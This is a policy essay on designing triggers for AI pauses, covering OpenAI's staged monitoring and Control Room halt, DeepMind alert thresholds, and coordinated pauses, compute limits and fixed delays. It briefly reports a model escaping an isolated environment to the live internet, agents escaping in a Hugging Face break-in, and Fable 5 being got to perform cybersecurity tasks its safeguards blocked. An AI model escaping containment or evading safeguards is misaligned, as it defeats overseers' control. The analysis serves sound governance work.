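OpenAI now monitors models in stages. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small piece of text. If something looks wrong, they pass it to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

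When the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the flag is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The burden of proof therefore falls on anyone who wants the activity to continue. OpenAI can afford this because the response costs little. At the hypothetical cost of $10 million a day for a full pause, stopping one activity for six hours would cost at most $2.5 million.

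A September incident triggered a much larger response. According to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, a model in an isolated environment found a way to reach the live internet, and OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

That pause covered much more than the activity that had set off the alert. It may have been the right decision, but staff who answer an alert now know that confirming it could stop work for many people for more than a week. At $10 million a day, an 11-day pause costs $110 million, so even a 5 percent chance of another one would add $5.5 million to the expected cost of a $2.5 million stop.

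OpenAI has since made it harder for people to prevent a forced response by doing nothing. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, describes a system called Control Room, which can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A monitor can order the halt itself. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests to the models until it works again. OpenAI already uses this arrangement for research on its frontier models. It lacks the weakness of the coup clause, under which aid continued for as long as officials avoided a decision.

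OpenAI also tested its expanded monitoring on a simulation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. The Tribune reports that the system could have alerted staff roughly 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the real breach. However, OpenAI designed the system after it knew how the break-in had happened, so the simulation was an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be. The company also has not shown how often staff dismiss an alert that later proves to be real.

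### Google DeepMind's early warnings

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection, and sets a lower *alert threshold* for each one. A model that reaches the alert threshold may reach the critical level before the company tests again, so the company has to prepare a response.

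The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level should depend on how fast models improve and how often the developer tests them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critical level is a score of 80 on some test and that scores rise by at most 5 points a month. If the developer tests every three months, the alert threshold should be no higher than 65. If models start improving twice as fast, the threshold should fall to 50, or the developer should test twice as often. A developer that does neither will lose the early warning.

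Google has been willing to report these alerts. Besides the cyber alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for helping people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it added safeguards as a precaution. The company could still release the model, so reporting the alert did it fairly little harm.

### Why some responses happened and others did not

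| System | Severity of the response | Clarity of the measurement | Who certifies | Was it carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank closure | Very high: the owners lose the bank | Exact ratios, based on uncertain loan values | Federal and state regulators | Usually, but too late to prevent losses |
| EU deficit fines | Moderate: 0.2% of GDP, now up to 0.05% every six months | Fairly clear statistics, then a judgement about effort | Ministers, on the Commission's recommendation | Findings, yes; fines, none by the end of 2025 |
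| Italian red zones | High, but easy to reverse | Formulas, fed by regional data | The national health minister | Yes, then reversed after a week |
| England's Tier 3 | High for the businesses that closed | No published cut-off | National ministers | Yes, after about ten days of talks |
| Village commons | Low at first | Neighbours and guards can watch | Users, or officials accountable to them | Usually, in communities that lasted |
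| OpenAI's alerts | Low for one activity, high for a wider pause | Automated flags, then human judgement | OpenAI staff | Yes, in September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind's alerts | Low | Test scores and expert judgement | Google DeepMind | Google has reported alerts and added safeguards |

The severity of a response does not by itself determine whether people carry it out. Bank closure is the most severe response in the table, yet American regulators closed hundreds of banks. The EU never collected a deficit fine, although a fine of 0.2 percent of GDP is much easier for a country to survive than closure is for a bank.

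The power of those who would bear the cost explains part of the difference. Most of the banks that regulators closed were small, and some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks with too little capital were more likely to get help or extra time. Germany and France were the two largest economies in the euro area. In terms of power, a frontier AI developer with thousands of customers and close ties to government seems closer to Germany than to a small bank.

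The outcome also depends on who loses if the certifier does nothing. When a regulator leaves a failing bank open, the FDIC's insurance fund may have to pay, so one powerful institution has a large stake in prompt closure. Nobody had a comparable stake in fining Spain. The other euro countries would each have gained a little from stricter discipline, and some of them expected to break the same rule. In the contest model, the FDIC resembles a strong coalition and the EU's finance ministers resemble a weak one.

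The deadline and the default probably helped as well. A bank regulator has to justify leaving a critically undercapitalised bank open, and OpenAI's staff have to justify letting a flagged activity continue. Until 2011, EU officials had to agree to act at every stage, and after the reform somebody still had to recommend the fine.

A firm deadline doesn't correct a bad measurement. Bank regulators obeyed the closure rule, but the insurance fund still lost about a quarter of the failed banks' assets because the trigger relied on values that the banks had an interest in overstating. In a graduated system for AI, independent testing at the early steps is therefore at least as important as the severity of the last step. If a developer's tests have underestimated the model's capabilities for a year, a certifier who orders a pause at the specified score will still be too late.

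## Other ways to lower the cost of admitting a trigger

A regulator can reduce how much a developer stands to lose from a finding that a trigger has been met, even without adding milder steps. The loss from a pause depends on whether rivals must pause too, how long the pause lasts, who pays for it and whether it follows automatically from the finding. Some rules also slow development without requiring such a finding.

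### Pausing every developer at once

Suppose $600 million of the developer's $900 million loss would come from customers moving to rivals. If every frontier developer had to pause for the same period, most of those customers would stay, and the developer's loss would fall to about $300 million. Rivals would also no longer have a reason to push for a finding on weak evidence.

The AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an early scheme of this kind in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). In their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some research, and the other developers pause related work once notified. The developers then study the danger, add safeguards and restart only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four ways to bring this about: public pressure, an agreement among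 developers, a single auditor who tests everyone's models, and a law.

OpenAI made a similar argument on 30 November 2026, when it proposed shared standards for passing successive capability thresholds. It cited its costly September pause and complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

Unfortunately, a shared pause also puts all the developers on the same side. Suppose four developers would each lose $300 million, and a safety coalition opposing them also has $300 million at stake. If each developer waits for another to pay the lawyers, the four will together spend about as much as one would alone, and the contest is even. If they pool their money through a trade association, their joint stake is $1.2 billion and they win four times in five. A lone developer with $900 million at stake would have won three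 times in four. A shared pause could therefore make a missed alarm slightly more likely, even though each developer has much less to lose. In 2003, the EU's finance ministers had this problem when they spared Germany and France.

Competition law is another obstacle, since an agreement among rivals to stop work can look like a cartel. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* reports that Dario Amodei, in his September plan for slowing AI development, asks the US government to eventually grant waivers so that American companies can agree on safety standards without breaking antitrust law. A legal duty to pause would avoid this problem, but governments would have to enact it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's plan, while President Trump rejected a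 slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, so a six-week pause would use up a fairly small part of it, but a year-long one might use it all. He considers a broad international slowdown unlikely soon because governments would struggle to verify it, according to 24 часа's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*.

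It isn't clear how much of the opposition to a pause comes from competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first would disappear if everyone stopped. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he wouldn't, a shared pause would reduce what Anthropic has at stake but wouldn't answer all of his objections.

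### Perplexity as a common measure

A shared rule works best with a measurement that means the same thing in every laboratory. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity for this purpose on 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. To measure it, researchers give a model text that they kept out of its training data. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

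log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 percent would score 0.69. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores. The third column below converts them into the probability a model typically gave the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
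|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | New "transformative capabilities", which he can't predict |

One attraction of perplexity is that a developer reporting a low score admits only that its model predicts text well, and it can learn the score before anyone has discovered what the model can do. That should make a finding less embarrassing, though the response it forces would be just as burdensome.

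Pachocki acknowledges that scores are hard to compare because developers use different test sets and train on different mixtures of data. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −80 for each. If one developer's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's splits it into 80 longer ones, their models score 0.80 and 1.00 respectively.

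Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix that problem, but the choice of text would still matter. OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, so a rival's model might do badly only because it hasn't learned how OpenAI's programmers write. Outsiders also can't verify the scores, as the Greek technology site InfoCom points out.

A common test set would help, but under a perplexity limit developers would want a mediocre score, and might leave out of training whatever text most resembled the test. Auditors usually look for leaked answers, because developers want high scores on most tests. Here they would have to look for models that predicted the test text suspiciously badly.

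Perplexity also does not capture improvements made after pre-training, as Pachocki accepts. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have permitted most of what OpenAI achieved in that time, including its reasoning models. Adding other measurements, as he suggests, would create more grounds for legal dispute.

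His last caveat is that nobody knows the lowest score any model could reach, because some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that limit, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence, so a measurement error of 0.01 that hardly mattered for GPT-4 could matter a great deal.

Pachocki set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI's post of 30 November gives no number either, and InfoCom notes that it doesn't say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A developer can easily endorse a limit while nobody knows whether its next model would exceed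 it, so its support won't really be tested until somebody proposes a number.

### Orders that expire

American federal judges can issue an emergency order before hearing from the person it restrains. The order lasts at most 14 days, unless the judge finds good cause to extend it once or the restrained person agrees to a longer one. The judge can act on fairly weak evidence because a mistake won't last long, but must hold a hearing before issuing a longer-lasting order.

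An AI certifier could do the same with a pause. Time limits on the later steps of a graduated response lower the stake in much the same way, by an amount that depends on who has to prove what at each renewal. Suppose a 90-day pause consists of six 15-day orders, each costing the developer $150 million. At each renewal, the evidence has a 20 percent chance of showing that the model is dangerous, a 30 percent chance of showing that it is safe, and a 50 percent chance of being inconclusive.

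If the certifier must prove danger again each time, the order has a 20 percent chance of renewal and the developer's stake in the first finding is about $187 million. If the developer must prove safety, the chance of renewal is 70 percent and the stake is about $441 million, still well below $900 million. Putting the burden on the certifier gives the developer much less reason to dispute the first finding, but also a reason to keep the evidence inconclusive, for example by delaying tests until the order runs out. A sensible compromise would put the burden on the certifier only if the developer has handed over its logs and admitted outside testers.

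An expiry date can end a measure that nearly everyone supports. The United States had a programme to protect high-risk chemical plants from terrorists, which Congress had to reauthorise periodically. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it. One senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme lapsed, even though its supporters hadn't lost an argument about whether chemical plants were dangerous. A developer facing an AI pause might likewise find it much easier to delay the renewal than to dispute the evidence.

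Renewal can also become a formality. A US national emergency ends unless the president renews it each year, yet presidents have renewed the one that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than four decades. If developers expect automatic renewal, they will fear a short order as much as a long one. The certifier could make renewal less routine by publishing new evidence each time and letting someone who didn't issue the first order decide whether to renew it.

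### Paying for the pause

Governments that kill infected livestock often pay the owners, partly so that farmers will report disease instead of hiding it. Fred Kuchler and Shannon Hamm (2000) studied a long-running American programme against scrapie, a fatal disease of sheep, and found that the number of infected animals farmers turned in rose and fell with the size of the payment relative to the market price of sheep.

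That is encouraging, since the payments were for animals that really had the disease. But Kuchler and Hamm also warned that a payment scheme could help sustain a disease by making infected animals valuable. Benjamin Gramig, Richard Horan and Christopher Wolf (2009) point out that a government can't see how careful a farmer was before an outbreak or whether the farmer is hiding an infection afterwards, and that a payment that encourages farmers to report a disease can also make them less careful to prevent it.

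International guidance on avian flu has therefore recommended paying most of a bird's market value, and never more than the full value. At the end of 2024, the US Department of Agriculture also began requiring farms that had already had an outbreak to pass a biosecurity audit to qualify for compensation for another.

For AI, a fund would most obviously pay for idle compute, the chips that a developer has bought or rented but may not use for training. Suppose idle compute accounts for the $300 million that the developer would lose even if its rivals paused too. If the fund paid 80 percent of that, the developer's stake would fall from $900 million to $660 million, and its chance of winning against the strong coalition would fall from 75 to 69 percent. The payment would do little by itself because the developer would still lose $600 million of business. If rivals also had to pause, the same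 payment would cut the developer's stake from $300 million to $60 million.

A developer that stops a training run may be able to use some of its chips to serve customers or run safety experiments, so a fund should pay only for the capacity the developer can't use.

Finding someone to pay would be hard. People feel sympathy for a farmer whose hens caught a virus from wild birds, but they might feel much less for a company that built the dangerous thing itself, particularly a rich one. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic had just raised $81 billion on the stock market. A levy on all frontier developers would be easier to defend, and would resemble the premiums banks pay for deposit insurance. It would give each developer a small reason to oppose findings against the others, but also a reason to want the others to be careful.

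Paying developers to pause could encourage them to raise false alarms. A developer whose training run was going badly, or that had rented more chips than it needed, would welcome a paid pause. Paying only part of a verified cost would mostly prevent this. Lost profits are much easier to exaggerate than chip rental, so a fund that covered them would replace disputes over the trigger with disputes over how much to pay. The fund should refuse to pay a developer that hid the incident or switched off required monitoring.

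### Separating the finding from the decision

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, including its foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, researchers at Amazon had reportedly got Fable 5 to perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back 19 days after the order.

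One agency had both judged the danger and chosen the response, using criteria that nobody outside it had seen. Anthropic argued that other available models could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The department lifted the controls after Anthropic privately agreed to several conditions, such as reporting malicious activity. The next developer therefore has little idea what would lead to a shutdown or how to end one.

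An independent body could instead have reported what the researchers did, how reliably the method worked and which other models could do the same. The department would then have decided how to respond. Anthropic might still have objected to the shutdown, but everyone could have argued from a public account of the facts.

In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but the power to ground an aircraft or rewrite the rules lies with the Federal Aviation Administration. The law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which removes one reason for an airline to fight the board's conclusions.

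A certifier who must choose between a pause and no pause has to turn a 30 percent chance of danger into a yes or a no, but under this arrangement an investigator can report the 30 percent. An official can then apply the standard-of-proof formula and order a safeguard that causes little disruption at that level of risk, but require a higher probability before ordering a shutdown.

Having investigators make the finding and an official decide the response works only if the official's decision is open. The developer's stake in the finding is roughly the cost of the response multiplied by how much the finding raises the chance of that response. If a $900 million pause would follow 95 percent of findings and almost never happen without one, the developer has about $855 million at stake and will fight the investigators almost as hard as it would have fought the official. Old Bailey juries left the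 sentence to the judge, but they still undervalued stolen goods because they knew what sentence would follow.

At the other extreme, a finding that never leads to anything costs little to make and, like Colin Powell's on Darfur, does little.

A duty to answer gives a finding some force without making the response automatic. The US Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each of the safety board's recommendations to the department, and must give reasons for refusing any part of one. For a fast-moving AI model, the deadline should be days. Such a duty would leave officials free to decline to act, but would prevent them from doing so silently, which is what the Obama administration did over Egypt's coup.

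Amodei's legislative outline, published on 30 November 2026, contains a version of this division. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models, and regulators could block a release, or even training and internal use, if they judged the risks unacceptable. Evaluators based inside each company would separately assess its safety practices. In September, according to 24 часа, Amodei had proposed letting such evaluators publish their main conclusions without the company's editorial control. That would give them more freedom than METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol.

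Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk assessments but asks who would decide whether an assessment is good enough. He also complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another that it treats as the real one. If companies can be more honest in one document than in another, investigators will need access to what the staff actually use, not just the document prepared for them.

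### Fixed delays

The simplest way to avoid a dispute over a finding is to use a rule that doesn't require one. Amodei's outline has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and a requirement that safety keep up with capability. Only the speed limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor, would slow development without anyone first finding a problem. Amodei compares the wait to a "control rod", the device that slows a nuclear reaction (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’*).

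Under this rule, every model has to wait, and a good test result wouldn't shorten the wait. A developer therefore has much less reason to hide a bad result, and a finding that the model is dangerous is less of an accusation.

American merger law has worked this way since 1976. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, whether or not anyone thinks the deal would harm competition. Officials review the deal during that time. They ask for more information, which extends the wait, in only a few percent of cases. One weakness is that companies don't have to report deals below a certain size. The economist Thomas Wollmann found that after Congress raised that size in 2000, mergers between competitors increased among the newly exempt deals.

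Fixed delays add up because they apply to harmless models too. Suppose a developer builds ten models and one is dangerous. A 60-day wait for each totals 600 days, of which 540 are spent on harmless models. Pausing only the dangerous model for 180 days would cause far less total delay. But if the developer's resistance meant the certifier ordered that pause only half the time, the dangerous model would have an even chance of facing no delay. People who fear a single catastrophic model may reasonably prefer the certain 60-day wait.

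A delay also doesn't settle what happens if testers find something alarming on day 50. If the developer may proceed anyway after day 60, the delay has only postponed the danger. If a regulator can extend the delay, it must make a finding to do so, and the developer will have as much reason to dispute that finding as it would under any other rule. The delay would at least have given the testers time to collect evidence.

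Anthropic's trial 14-day wait would apply to newly trained models that advance the company's capabilities, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. The wait therefore still depends on a small trigger, because somebody has to decide whether a model advances capabilities enough to count and when its training finished. A developer that released many slightly better models could argue that none of them had to wait. These questions are narrower than whether a model is dangerous, but someone other than the developer still needs to answer them.

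Anthropic's six-week training delay also didn't require a finding that a trigger had been met. The company moved the start of pre-training from November to January while smaller research projects continued. It has assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur. Amodei could describe all this as holding the company to a higher standard, which is much easier than announcing that its next model might be dangerous.

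WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which makes it harder to argue that announcing a slowdown will always ruin a developer's share price. The rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks and its shares had been volatile.

A fixed delay holds back more progress as AI development speeds up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. If so, six weeks in late 2026 held back roughly as much progress as 12 weeks would have in 2025. Developers will probably ask for shorter waits as this continues, while safety researchers will point out that they need as many days as before to run their tests.

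### Standing limits

A standing limit goes further than a delay by prohibiting development beyond a fixed point. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the world might agree to limit how fast frontier AI capability grows each year. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt superintelligence development, proposed a much stricter limit in a draft international agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which SB 53 starts to apply. It would also monitor smaller runs, track AI chips and ban research that could make the limit ineffective.

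Under the MIRI draft, a developer would break the rule by passing 10²⁴ operations, even if its model turned out to be harmless, so nobody would have to show that a particular model was dangerous. This leaves much less to argue about after an alarming test result, when the evidence is confusing and the developer has already spent the money.

With a standing limit, the argument happens earlier, when governments decide whether to adopt it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will ever face a $900 million pause under a trigger. While legislators debate the rule, its expected loss is only $90 million. A standing limit that would certainly cost it $900 million gives it ten times as much reason to oppose the bill. A trigger is easier to enact because nobody knows whom it will hurt, but harder to certify later because by then the developers who would lose money are known.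 The MIRI researchers admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist. The permanent ban on superintelligence proposed by Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would presumably meet similar resistance.

People can still dispute whether a developer has complied with a limit. Inspectors would have to find hidden data centres, add up computing operations spread across several sites and decide whether two related runs count as one. These disputes could be serious, especially between governments that distrust each other. But chip tracking and inspections can help to establish what somebody did with a set of chips, which is usually easier than judging whether a model has become dangerous.

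A limit based on compute also goes out of date. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year (an invented rate), then after five years a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that would have taken 32 times as many operations at the start. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that rules aimed at a model's characteristics, such as its training compute, may age quickly and may be hard for regulators to update. They would instead regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI.

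MIRI's ban on certain research is meant to slow that improvement. If the ban doesn't fully succeed, the authority in charge will have to lower the limit from time to time, and each reduction will require a finding that smaller training runs have become dangerous. Every developer working just below the old limit would have a reason to dispute that finding.
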